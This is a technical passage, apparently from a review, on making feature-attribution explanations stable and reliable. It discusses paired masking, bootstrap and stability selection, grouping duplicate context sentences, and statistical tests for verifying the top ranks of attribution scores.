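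The error in a weight comes from the sum of the products cᵢⱼrᵢ. Taking the complement of a mask reverses the sign of cᵢⱼ, so if both masks have the same residual, their products cancel. Interactions between two units always contribute equally to both residuals, because the product of two entries keeps its sign when both entries change theirs.

In the bridge example, the residual depends only on whether a mask keeps exactly one of the two date sentences. If a mask does, its complement does too, so both have the same residual. With twenty independent masks, the two sentences appear in reverse order in about a fifth of runs. Ten complementary pairs give weights of 4.06 and 3.31 every time, as long as the pairs are varied enough to separate all six sentences. In the model that needs either A or B, pairing gives both units a weight of exactly 0.5, so the user sees a tie instead of an arbitrary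 order.

*Shapley Values* proves that paired KernelSHAP is also exact when no interaction involves more than two units. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why pairing helps more generally by showing that paired KernelSHAP gives the same Shapley values as a paired regression that also includes a term for every pair of units. In tests with 10,000 samples, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) found that unpaired sampling was less accurate than paired sampling on every dataset.

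Pairing can also make estimates worse. Interactions among three units do change sign, so their errors don't cancel, and a pair of masks uses two queries but gives only one independent draw. With half-and-half masks, pairing helps if interactions among even numbers of units contribute more to the residual variance than those among odd numbers. For three interchangeable copies of a fact and 100 masks, pairing lowers s from 0.050 to 0.035. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for its own family of estimators and confirms that pairing can make them worse when the condition fails.

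Pairing masks carries a further risk for sparse surrogates with small budgets. If ContextCite's 32 masks for 98 sentences came in 16 pairs, the second mask of each pair would not help separate the sentences' effects. The standard deviation of chance correlations between columns would rise from 0.18 to 0.25, and LASSO would confuse sentences more often.

### Choosing the most informative masks

A method can also choose each new mask based on what remains uncertain. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) introduced EAGLE in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. EAGLE first fits a Bayesian linear surrogate to ten random samples. It then generates 1,000 candidates and scores each by multiplying its closeness to the input by the surrogate's uncertainty in that direction. It queries the model only on the ten highest-scoring candidates, and repeats the cycle until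 it has used its budget of 500 queries.

They compared the top five features from repeated runs on 50 inputs per dataset, using the Jaccard index:

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult Income | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
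| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

EAGLE beat LIME on all six datasets. It also matched the consistency of BayesLIME, an earlier method that selects samples by uncertainty, with 60 to 240 queries instead of 500. Better selection reduces the number of queries needed for a given accuracy, but EAGLE's theoretical error still falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many queries. If units interact, the best linear weights also depend on which masks the fit uses, so EAGLE may produce slightly different weights from LIME's.

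The older methods lost their advantages in this comparison. GLIME was less stable than LIME on five of the six datasets. US-LIME, which samples near the model's decision boundary, had an index of 0.53 on COMPAS, compared with 0.77 for LIME. However, *ITL-LIME* (2025) reported scores of 0.91 for US-LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 0.79 for LIME. The datasets and settings differ, so a gain reported in one paper is weak evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere.

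### Repeatable output with the same error

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the randomness altogether. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster containing the record nearest to the case, and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for that cluster. In tests on one case from each of three medical datasets, DLIME gave the same explanation for a case in all ten runs. LIME's explanations had average Jaccard distances (1 minus the Jaccard index) of 0.09 to 0.58, depending on the dataset and model.

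DLIME's weights still contain errors, because the training records are a sample. The hepatitis dataset had only 80 usable records and about 20 features, so the regression had at most 64 training records. A different group of patients would have produced different weights, which DLIME would also have repeated exactly on every run. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets may make the explanations less accurate.

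DLIME's stability scores vary between studies. *ITL-LIME* reports 100% agreement, as expected from a deterministic method, but Chugh and colleagues report an index of only 0.12 to 0.41. Something in their version, perhaps the clustering, presumably changed between runs.

Fixing the random seed also repeats the error of a single draw. With s = 0.02 and two units 0.02 apart, 24% of seeds put the pair in the wrong order. Someone who tries 20 seeds will almost certainly find one that gives the order they prefer.

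### The cost of querying a language model

Knab and colleagues point out that LIME's stability and efficiency problems are linked, and for large models, improving stability takes a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues found that LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of samples, and that a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 samples on an image network. EAGLE took 8.2 seconds for 500 queries to a random forest, while LIME took 0.1 seconds. That overhead makes little sense for such a fast model, but EAGLE could easily save more time than it adds if each query took a second.

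A language model must process a shortened prompt for each mask. If the full context has 20,000 tokens and masks keep half of it, 64 masks take about 640,000 tokens. The 800 masks needed to resolve a gap of 0.02 would take 8 million, and the 12,200 needed for a gap of 0.005 would take 122 million. Resampling masks already run through the model requires no new queries, but it adds no new evidence about the model. Methods that sample until they can certify the top K ranks save queries mainly when the gaps are wide.

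Liaw and colleagues reduce the number of queries by using more information from each one. They estimate how the output would change if each token were removed on its own, which would normally take one evaluation per token. Their algorithm uses derivatives from inside the network and directly evaluates only the tokens whose estimates are least certain. The number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, and halving the error takes a little over twice as many evaluations, rather than four times as many.

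The guarantee requires the model's higher-order derivatives to shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues checked this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method also needs access to the network, which a text interface doesn't provide. Because it measures the effect of removing one token at a time, it would miss a fact that the prompt states twice.

**Non-deterministic answers** raise the cost further. If random variation in the model's answers has a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of a weight becomes

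$$s=2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n}}$$

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, reaching the same accuracy takes five times as many queries. Fixing the mask seed no longer guarantees identical explanations, and complementary pairs no longer give exact weights.

For a fixed number of queries, it is better to use a new mask each time than to query each masked prompt several times and average the answers. This is because a new mask helps to average out both sources of error, while a repeated answer reduces only one. With 100 queries, s is 0.045 for 100 different masks and 0.057 for 25 masks with four answers each.

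The noise is worst when the user can record only whether a particular answer appeared. If the model gives that answer about half the time, τ is 0.5, and reaching an s of 0.02 takes 2,600 queries instead of 100. Scoring a fixed response, as ContextCite does, requires an interface that reports token probabilities.

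## Bootstrap aggregation and stability selection

Once a model has answered n masked queries, a user can refit the surrogate to the stored answers as often as they like without calling the model again. Bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, uses this to imitate repeated runs at almost no cost. For a sparse surrogate, it has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random masks and store each mask with its output and, if the method uses a kernel, its kernel weight.
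2. Draw n of these records at random with replacement. Some masks appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Fit the LASSO surrogate to this resample with the same λ, and record the weights and the support.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times.
5. Average each unit's weight over the resamples, counting absences as zero, and record its selection frequency.

The refits take little compute. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) reported that 100 LASSO fits with 1,000 variables took about ten seconds on an ordinary processor of the time.

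If the run used complementary pairs of masks, the resampling has to keep each pair together, because the two masks are not independent. Cross-validation on a resample can put copies of the same mask in both the fitting group and the test group, which makes a weak penalty look better than it is.

### What the resamples measure

The spread of a unit's weight across resamples estimates s, the standard error of that weight between fresh runs. Unlike the textbook formula for standard errors, this estimate allows for uneven kernel weights. It becomes unreliable when one or two masks carry nearly all the kernel weight, because each resample has a 37% chance of missing any given mask.

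Bagging doesn't reduce the error in the weights. With least squares and many more masks than units, the average over resamples is almost exactly the weight from the original fit. Averaging eight fresh runs divides the error by √8, while averaging 8,000 resamples of one run leaves it almost unchanged.

When a method has a selection step, bagging makes the weights a little more stable because it smooths the cut-off. Suppose a unit's target weight equals the LASSO threshold of 0.04, with s = 0.02. If the method refits the selected units by least squares, as LIME does, the unit's weight jumps between zero and more than 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across runs. Bagging reduces this to 0.022. Plain LASSO has no jump to smooth, and bagging reduces its standard deviation by only about 8%.

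Selection frequencies from a single run are also much less certain than they look, because every resample shares the error in that run's weights. A unit with a target weight of 0.05 enters the support in 69% of fresh runs, but its frequency across the resamples of one run would be below 22% in a tenth of runs and above 96% in another tenth. For a unit exactly at the threshold, every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The frequencies that Zhou and colleagues plotted for the breast tumour case don't have this problem, because each of their 100 explanations used 1,000 new samples.

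Ranking the units by selection frequency also adds little. With half-and-half masks, all the weights have about the same standard error, so a unit's frequency depends only on the size of its weight in the original fit. The frequencies therefore reproduce that run's ranking, including its errors. They also fail to distinguish between strong units. In the earlier ten-unit example, even the weakest unit would typically enter the support in over 99% of resamples, so most of the list would be tied at 100%.

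**Resampling cannot add information that is missing from the original queries.** In the earlier example of a fact with five copies, 36% of runs with 32 masks never hide all five copies at once. Every resample of such a run gives the same empty explanation.

### Bolasso

*Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) uses the bootstrap to choose the support instead of averaging the weights. It fits LASSO to each of m resamples (Bach used 128), keeps only the variables that have nonzero weights in every fit, and refits those by least squares on the full data.

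The method relies on the penalty λ shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. At that rate, LASSO selects all the relevant variables with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast, and it selects each combination of irrelevant variables with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. An irrelevant variable should therefore be missing from the support of at least one resample, and intersecting the supports removes it. Bach proved that this finds the right support as n grows, even when the irrepresentable condition fails and plain LASSO cannot. A follow-up, *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009), extended the result to high-dimensional data with a two-step procedure.

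The argument fails when the penalty is fixed. With λ fixed at 0.01, as in ContextCite, and a large mask budget, the lasso would select the irrelevant sentence C from the earlier example in nearly every resample, because C's column resembles those of two relevant sentences. Bolasso would therefore keep C.

Requiring unanimity is also very strict. A unit that enters the support in 99% of resamples has only a 28% chance of entering it in all 128. Bach therefore tested a softer version that keeps variables selected in at least 90% of resamples. The table gives the prediction errors on four standard regression datasets.

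| Dataset | LASSO | Bagged LASSO | Bolasso | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompg | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Imports | 7.8 | 8.0 | 20.7 | 8.2 |
| Machine | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Housing | 28.0 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

On Imports, requiring unanimity more than doubled the error, presumably because it removed useful variables. The 90% version avoided this. The other differences were small compared with the variation between test sets, which had a standard deviation of about 20 on Machine. Ordinary bagging hardly changed the error on any dataset.

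With half-and-half masks and uncorrelated columns, Bolasso amounts to a higher cut-off on the weights. For s = 0.02, the strict version raises the cut-off from 0.04 to about 0.09, and the 90% version raises it to about 0.066. A user could get nearly the same support by applying the matching cut-off to the least-squares weights from the original fit.

### Stability selection and its error bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection uses selection frequencies to bound the expected number of falsely selected variables. It draws random subsamples of half the data without replacement, runs LASSO or another selection method on each, and keeps the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π. If the user tries several values of the regularization parameter λ, each variable's highest frequency across those values is compared with π. About 100 subsamples are enough in practice,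 and Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results.

Let V be the number of irrelevant units that the method keeps, and q the average number of units that LASSO selects from a subsample. Then

$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,d}$$

For d = 50 units, q = 5 and π = 0.8, the bound is 25/(0.6 × 50) = 0.83. The argument behind it is short:

1. If LASSO does no worse than random guessing and treats all irrelevant units alike, it selects any one of them from a subsample with a probability of at most q/d, which is 0.1 here.
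2. Split the data into two halves. They share no observations, so LASSO selects the same irrelevant unit from both with a probability of at most 0.1² = 0.01.
3. A unit with a frequency of 80% is missing from 20% of the halves. Those absences can spoil at most 40% of the pairs, so both halves select the unit in at least 60% of pairs.
4. A proportion that averages at most 0.01 can reach 0.6 with a probability of at most 0.01/0.6 = 0.017. Over 50 units, that adds up to 0.83.

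An average of up to 0.83 false selections is fairly high for an explanation of five units. Raising π to 0.9 lowers the bound to 0.63, while reducing q to 3 instead lowers it to 0.30.

The stronger of the two assumptions in Step 1 is exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels of irrelevant units would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this is not guaranteed to hold for real data.

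They also tested the method on bacterial gene activity, using 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes could have no real connection with the outcome. On the ordinary LASSO path, three of the six genes stood out, and cross-validation chose a model that included 14 shuffled genes. When they plotted selection frequencies instead, at least four of the six stood out. All six stood out when the researchers also varied each gene's penalty at random, a method they call the randomised LASSO.

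Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. Their version draws the subsamples in complementary pairs, two halves of the data that don't overlap, and its bound holds even for a single pair. But it redefines a mistake as keeping a variable that LASSO would rarely select from half the data. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, the bound therefore no longer limits the total number of irrelevant variables kept.

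Mild assumptions about the shape of the frequencies' distribution tighten the bound. If the share of pairs in which both halves select a variable has a single-peaked distribution, the bound in the example falls from 0.83 to 0.41 with 50 pairs. A stronger assumption, which Shah and Samworth based on simulations, lowers the bound from 0.42 to 0.04 for 100 units with q = 5 and π = 0.8. In their simulations, the method exceeded its target error in only one case, where it averaged 1.034 mistakes against a limit of 1.

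### Applying the bound to explanations

Masked queries meet some of these theorems' assumptions better than most data do. The theorems require independent observations, which a method provides by design if it draws its masks independently. Exchangeability also holds exactly if the model's output does not depend on the irrelevant units and the mask distribution is symmetric across units. Methods such as EAGLE choose new queries based on earlier answers, so their observations are not independent.

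It is harder to define a false selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that irrelevant variables have weights of exactly zero, but a language model's output may depend slightly on every sentence. A relevant unit can also have a weight of zero. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of A and B is present, and 0 otherwise, both units have a target weight of zero even though the output depends only on them.

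Shah and Samworth's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on true weights. A user could instead call a selection false if the unit's target weight is below the LASSO threshold, but the guarantee is then weak because such units can have selection probabilities of up to about 50%. At π = 0.8, the theorem guarantees only that the method keeps at most 83% as many of these units as a single fit to half the masks would.

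Another drawback of halving the data is that the frequencies describe runs with n/2 masks, which are noisier than the user's full run. The next table gives the probability of selection for a threshold of 0.04 and σ = 0.1.

| Target weight | Run of 100 masks | Half-size subsample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 64% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 92% |

An irrelevant unit enters the support three times as often, so the subsamples need a stricter penalty than the full run.

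Splitting the masks in half loses more precision when the number of masks, n, is close to the number of units, d. With 40 units and 100 masks, the standard error of a least-squares weight is about 0.026 in the full run and 0.067 in each half. LASSO is less affected if few units matter, but ContextCite's example with 98 sentences and 32 masks would leave only 16 masks per half, and chance correlations between the columns of the mask matrix would be stronger.

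The bound is informative only when d is much larger than q², so it may be useless for short texts. In the bridge example with 20 masks and λ = 0.01, nearly all six sentences would enter the support in every half. With q close to 6, the bound allows ten false selections among six sentences. Keeping only the first two units on the LASSO path would lower the bound to 1.1, which is still uninformative because the path could then include at most two false selections anyway.

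### Vote splitting

Stability selection can also drop the most important information because two variables share it. Faletto and Bien (2022) proved this for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. The outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less, on an observed variable, X₃. The data also contain X₁ and X₂, two almost identical noisy copies of the hidden variable.

LASSO first selects one of the two copies, X₁ or X₂, effectively at random, and then X₃. If each fit stops at two variables, the selection frequencies approach ½ for X₁, ½ for X₂ and 1 for X₃. With a threshold of π = 0.8, stability selection would keep only X₃, although either copy alone would predict the outcome better.

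The theorem describes a limit, and its error term only roughly halves as n goes from 100 to a million, so Faletto and Bien's simulation is better evidence for datasets of ordinary size. It had 200 observations and 100 variables, of which ten were copies of a hidden variable, ten were weaker but relevant, and 80 were irrelevant. Many of the weaker variables were selected more often than the copies. For most model sizes, the variables chosen by stability selection also predicted new data less accurately than those chosen by a single LASSO fit, so making a selection more repeatable can make it less faithful.

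Variables split the vote only when they compete for selection, and redundancy in the model's response doesn't necessarily make them compete. In the earlier model that needs either A or B, LASSO selects both in nearly every subsample, as long as the masks hide them independently. A and B would split the vote if the method always hid them together, or if it kept a fixed number of units and had only one place left for the two.

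Having many copies of a fact causes a different problem with a similar result. Suppose any one of five sentences is enough for the answer, and the run uses 100 masks. About 20% of half-size subsamples contain no mask that hides all five, so LASSO selects none of the copies in those subsamples. On average, each copy's selection frequency must therefore be below 80%, and stability selection with π = 0.8 would often return none of them.

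### Clusters and subspaces

Faletto and Bien address this problem with cluster stability selection, which divides the variables into clusters and records how often LASSO selects at least one member of each. In the three-variable example, the cluster of two copies has a selection frequency close to 1 and ranks at least as high as X₃ when n is large. The error bounds still hold, with clusters in place of single variables.

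The clusters have to come from prior knowledge or a separate analysis, and large clusters are more likely to pass the threshold by chance. At the 16% rate in the table above, a cluster of ten unrelated, irrelevant sentences would have at least one member in the support in 82% of subsamples, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8. Counting selections by cluster also doesn't help with the five copies, because the cluster isn't counted in a subsample where none of them has an effect.

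After selecting a cluster, the method replaces its members with a weighted average. Averaging makes sense for several noisy measurements of one quantity. For redundant sentences, it treats keeping one copy as half as good as keeping both, even though one copy is enough.

In *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) give a variable partial credit when correlated variables are selected in its place, rather than grouping variables into fixed clusters. The credit depends on how closely a linear combination of the selected variables can reproduce the missing one. In their breast cancer data, the genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, so if a subsample selects only EIF5B, H3F3A still gets a credit of at least 0.974² = 0.95. Even if half the subsamples select only H3F3A and the other half select only EIF5B, each gene has a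 stability of about 0.97.

Their algorithm then returns several stable models instead of one. If H3F3A can replace EIF5B, and IL1RN can replace IAPP, it can list all four combinations of one gene from each pair. On a synthetic dataset with a threshold of 0.8, the three methods gave these results:

| Method | Variables kept | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 0 | 17.38 |
| Cluster stability selection | 8 | 9.20 |
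| Subspace stability selection | 12 | 0.32 |

The gain on real gene data was smaller, and predictions were comparable or better. For explanations, the benefit depends on correlation between the mask columns. When the columns are uncorrelated, the measure reduces to ordinary selection frequency, so it would not reflect that A and B are interchangeable. With few masks, unrelated sentences also get some credit by chance. In a run with 32 masks and five sentences in the support, a sentence unrelated to those five gets an average credit of about 0.16.

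### Decorrelation and the Stable Lasso

Another approach is to decorrelate the variables before running LASSO, so that they no longer substitute for one another. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2025) ranks the variables by predictive power, then subtracts from each one whatever the higher-ranked variables can reproduce. It applies stability selection to the resulting uncorrelated columns.

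Stability, measured with Nogueira and colleagues' Φ, rose from about 0.2 to 0.75 on the bacterial gene data and from about 0.15 to 0.63 on gene data from rats. The 0.75 partly reflects the tuning rule from *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024), which picks the smallest λ that reaches a stability of 0.75, so the improvement is that such a λ now exists.

The order of the variables largely determines the result. In a small example with two perfectly correlated variables, the method selected whichever came first. In a simulation without the ranking step, the selections were still stable, but the F1 score, which combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of relevant variables found, was zero at every threshold.

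The Stable Lasso, described earlier, gives top-ranked variables a lighter penalty. The same group released it in November 2025. Nouraie and colleagues tested it on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 variables in five highly correlated groups. It had a median stability of 0.75 and a higher F1 score than ordinary, adaptive and randomised LASSO at every threshold. One version of the adaptive LASSO, which sets its penalties from an initial LASSO fit, was even more stable but very inaccurate. The randomised LASSO performed so poorly with new random penalties in each subsample that the researchers used the same ones throughout.

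They also warn that almost any fixed set of unequal penalties makes selection more stable, because it favors the same variables among correlated ones in every run. Bad penalties can make a method select the same irrelevant variables every time.

Both methods compute their ranking once from the full dataset and use it for every subsample, so the stability scores leave out variation in the ranking itself. The scores therefore overstate how well two runs of an explanation would agree, because each run would compute a new ranking from new masks.

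*2D Stability Selection* (2026) instead adds several levels of random noise to the variables and averages the selection frequencies across those levels. It mainly targets irrelevant variables that correlate with relevant ones, not ties between relevant variables.

### Resampling LIME explanations

Few studies have applied these methods to explanations. The reported gains for Bolasso, the Stable Lasso, and methods based on clusters, subspaces or decorrelation come from ordinary regression data, much of it simulated or from genetics. One LIME variant in Knab and colleagues' survey trains a decision forest as its surrogate, which resembles bagging because forests usually fit each tree to a different resample. Other variants change how LIME draws its samples.

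*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) uses a method closer to the algorithm at the start of this section. It fits several bootstrapped surrogates to one prediction and measures how much they agree on the feature ranking. Disagreement is a useful sign that the ranking is unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the surrogates all share any errors in their common samples.

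Resampling is most useful when new queries are impossible. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) considers users who have only a fixed set of inputs and outputs. It compares bootstrap intervals for the explanation's weights with intervals from BayesLIME, which uses Bayesian regression, on the same fixed data. BayesLIME's intervals contained the correct value less than 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide, and the bootstrap did better. The comparison puts BayesLIME at a disadvantage, because it normally chooses its own queries.

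A user who can still query the model can do better by drawing more samples. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), which introduced BayesLIME, gives a formula for the number of extra samples needed to reach a chosen interval width. The width of bootstrap intervals shrinks in proportion to s, so a user whose intervals are too wide to separate two units can also estimate how many more masks are needed.

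## Grouping units and reporting only the ranks that hold

More masks and more resampling will never produce a dependable order for two interchangeable sentences. A user can instead treat them as one unit or report them as tied.

### Merging duplicates before masking

In the bridge example, sentences 3 and 5 both give the opening year. If the user merges them, every mask keeps both or hides both, so the logit of "1931" is always 3.48 or −3.89. The group gets a weight of 7.37, the sum of the two separate weights. The residual is now zero, so the weights no longer vary between runs.

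The gain from grouping is larger when a fact has more copies. If any one of five sentences is enough for the answer, independent masks give each sentence a weight of 0.063, or 0.31 in total. Merging the five into one group gives it a weight of 1, because half the masks hide the whole fact instead of one in 32. Cluster stability selection can't provide this gain because it groups units only after the queries.

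Merging also changes the faithfulness test. In the bridge example, R² rises from 0.78 to 1, partly because the test masks no longer include the awkward cases with only one copy. The two R² values therefore measure faithfulness on different sets of masks.

Coarser units can make rankings more stable even without duplicates. Combining 98 sentences into 14 paragraphs cuts the number of pairs from 4,753 to 91, and 32 masks then outnumber the units. Coarser grids also gave more stable rankings in the document-image experiments. But a paragraph with ten sentences worth 0.03 each would outrank a single decisive sentence worth 0.25, and two sentences with opposite effects in the same paragraph would cancel out. The user also has to search the paragraph for the sentence that mattered. It makes sense to merge only passages that a reader would accept or reject together.

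### Finding the copies

Few documents come with a list of their duplicates. Yuan and colleagues built such lists automatically for a procedure they call set-level masking. It starts from one region of a document and an answer that the region supports:

1. A model that reads both images and text looks at the region, the question and the answer. It writes down the supporting fact in one sentence, along with key strings such as "92%".
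2. A search collects other blocks of text from pages that contain a key string or rank in the top ten of a keyword search for the fact.
3. The same model looks at each block and decides whether it establishes the fact on its own, with the same entity and the same value.
4. The procedure masks the original region and all the accepted blocks together.

The definition of a copy is strict. "About a third" does not count as a copy of "33%", and neither do two passages that establish the fact only when read together.

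Yuan and colleagues tested the procedure on questions whose fact had a copy in the input. When they masked only the original region, 76–86% of three models' correct answers stayed correct. Masking the automatically detected set reduced this to 32–38%, and masking every annotated copy reduced it to 20–24%. The detected set therefore produced about 78% of the further drop that masking every copy did, but with only 25 to 29 questions per model, the 95% intervals run from roughly 50% to just over 100%. Masking the same amount of unrelated text changed the share of answers that stayed correct by less than five percentage points.

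The detector found only 47% of the pages with annotated copies, and half the pages it accepted were not in the annotations. A reviewer checked those 28 pages and found that ten did contain copies, which raised precision to 68% and recall to 55%, still below the 70% target. Masking worked better than these figures suggest because it needed only the copies on the six pages that the model saw. For one of the models, the detector found a copy for 21 of the 29 questions.

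A cruder rule, masking every block that contains a key string, reduced survival further, to 8–21%. But it masked three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were copies, compared with 61% for the verified sets. It also changed whether the models were right on 9.5% of the control questions, which had no annotated copy, compared with 3.3%.

Yuan and colleagues did not refit a surrogate with the detected groups as units, but the effect of detection errors is easy to work out. If the detector finds four of the five copies, the group and the missed copy can still replace each other, so each gets a weight of 0.5, which is far from 1 but much better than 0.063. Wrongly adding a passage to the group mixes its effect into the group's weight, which may be harder to notice. The user should also settle the groups before the first run, so that every run has the same units.

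Like any other masking score, a group's weight can't show which copy the model used. Merging also hides real differences. In the bridge example, sentence 3 alone gives a slightly higher probability of "1931" than sentence 5 alone. Two extra queries would reveal this difference and show that either sentence is enough. The explanation should list every member of the group, so that someone who needs a citation can pick the official record over the forum post.

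### Testing which ranks hold

When units are not duplicates, the user can keep them separate and report only the order that the data support. Goldwasser and Hooker developed tests that take a finished set of scores with their standard errors and determine how many of the top ranks are reliable.

The tests build on *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025). If all the weights have the same standard error s and independent, normal errors, comparing the top unit with the runner-up is enough to verify the top rank. At α = 0.05, the top unit passes if it leads by more than 1.96 × √2 s, or about 2.77s. The cut-off is two-sided because the top unit is picked using the same data, and if the two units were tied, either could have led by that much. The cut-off does not depend on the number of other units.

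There are two ways to use this test:

- **To verify an order,** compare the first unit with all those below it. If it passes, do the same for the second, and so on until a unit fails. The probability that any verified rank is wrong is at most α. The errors don't add up over the steps, because a false claim further down the list must first get past the earliest wrong one.
- **To verify a top-K set,** choose K in advance and compare every unit in the set with every unit outside it. The order within the set doesn't matter.

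The k-stability measure described earlier also looks for a reliable top section, but it has no such error guarantee.

Verifying an order takes more masks than repeating it. In the ten-unit example, 100 masks give a cut-off of 0.055, almost three times the gap between neighbours, so most runs verify no ranks. Although 800 masks are enough for two runs to agree on the order of a neighbouring pair, they verify the top unit's rank in only about half of runs. Verifying it in 90% of runs would take about 2,100 masks.

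Comparing only the top two units is unsafe if standard errors differ across units, because a lower-ranked unit with a very noisy weight might really be the best. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, comparing the top unit with the runner-up gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the proper test, which also includes the noisy unit, gives 0.42. Half-and-half masks largely avoid this problem because they give the weights nearly equal standard errors.

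The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful, since a surrogate estimates all its weights from the same masks. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) criticises the tests for assuming independence and normal scores. Its alternative repeatedly drops the lower half of the features and concentrates computation on the rest. The guarantee for this method assumes that the top K contain no ties, so it doesn't cover interchangeable units.

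*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) handles correlated errors directly. For each pair of units i and j on opposite sides of the cut, compute

$$D_{ij}=\frac{\hat w_i-\hat w_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_j)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w_i,\hat w_j)}}$$

If the smallest of these values is above 1.96, the top-K set holds at the 5% level. Refitting the surrogate to resamples of the stored masks gives the variances and covariances. The cut-off stays at 1.96 for any number of units, whereas Tukey's method, which controls the error rate across all pairwise comparisons, would require a cut-off of about 3.16 for ten units.

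Goldwasser and Hooker tried their tests on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. They explained 30 predictions from each dataset and repeated every explanation 50 times. The error rate never exceeded α, but the tests often verified few ranks. On the German Credit data, at α = 0.05, the tests could not verify even the top feature for over 25% of the inputs. The median input had one verified rank, and raising α to 0.2 increased this to two. Each run estimated Shapley values from about 2,000 feature subsets, so too little sampling was not the obvious cause.

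### Sampling until the ranks hold

Drawing more samples and repeating an ordinary test until it passes inflates the error rate, so Goldwasser and Hooker designed two procedures meant to give the correct top K with probability at least 1 − α.

When a comparison between two features fails, StableSHAP estimates how many samples the comparison needs, discards the old samples for both features and draws new ones. This works for a version of Shapley estimation that uses separate samples for each feature. On one census record, the top feature led by a wide margin and never needed more than the initial 100 samples, so the additional samples went to the close comparisons. A surrogate can't do this because all its units share the same samples, so discarding them for one pair means discarding the whole run.

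SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a sequential probability ratio test. With α = 0.1 and the paper's other settings, it stops when the data are eight times as likely under the observed gap as under a tie. It suits methods with shared masks but needs stronger evidence. With a cap of 50,000 samples, it verified the order of the top five features too rarely to report a result on any of the five datasets at α = 0.1, but it did verify which features were in the top five on all of them. A version for LIME, with a cap of 100,000 samples, failed to order the top five on two datasets.

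Exact ties are a problem for both procedures. StableSHAP gives a tied pair another chance to pass by luck after every failure, and two attempts at α = 0.1 allow an error rate of 19%. SPRT-SHAP computes a likelihood ratio between the gap observed in the data and a tie, and for tied units that ratio will eventually cross any threshold if sampling never stops. The experiments don't show how much this matters, because the published error rates, all at or below α, cover only inputs for which the procedure verified all K ranks in at least 90% of runs, which leaves out most near-ties. A user with redundant units should therefore set a firm limit on sampling and accept "tied" as a possible result.

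### Rank intervals and partial orders

Verifying ranks from the top down has an awkward consequence. If the first two units are tied, the procedure stops immediately and reports nothing, even if both are far ahead of the rest. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) avoids this by giving each unit a range of ranks. It tests every pair, corrects for the number of tests, and then counts:

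- best possible rank = 1 + the number of units clearly above this one
- worst possible rank = d − the number of units clearly below it

With probability at least 1 − α, all the ranges are correct simultaneously. If the estimates in the ten-unit example happened to equal their targets, 100 masks would settle the order of only 15 of the 45 pairs. The top unit would have a range of 1–5 and the fifth a range of 1–9. With 800 masks, every range would extend at most one place in either direction.

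The ranges are wider than they need to be. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, all the ranges were correct in almost 100% of trials, when the target was 90%. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure tended to verify more top ranks on the same data. The ranges do handle zeros sensibly. In a dataset with 118 features, the model did not use 31, and all 31 had the same range, covering the bottom 31 places.

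Ties of this kind don't always form separate groups. Unit 1 may be tied with unit 2, and unit 2 with unit 3, while unit 1 clearly ranks above unit 3. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows such results in a Hasse diagram, where a line runs down from one feature to another only if all of a set of equally good models agree on that order.

Applying the same unanimity rule to repeated runs would waste information because the rule ignores the size of the gaps. When two units are 0.02 apart and s = 0.02, eight runs all give the right order only 11% of the time, while a test on the pooled masks verifies the order in about half of cases. Adding runs makes unanimity less likely and the pooled test stronger.

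### The case for a single list

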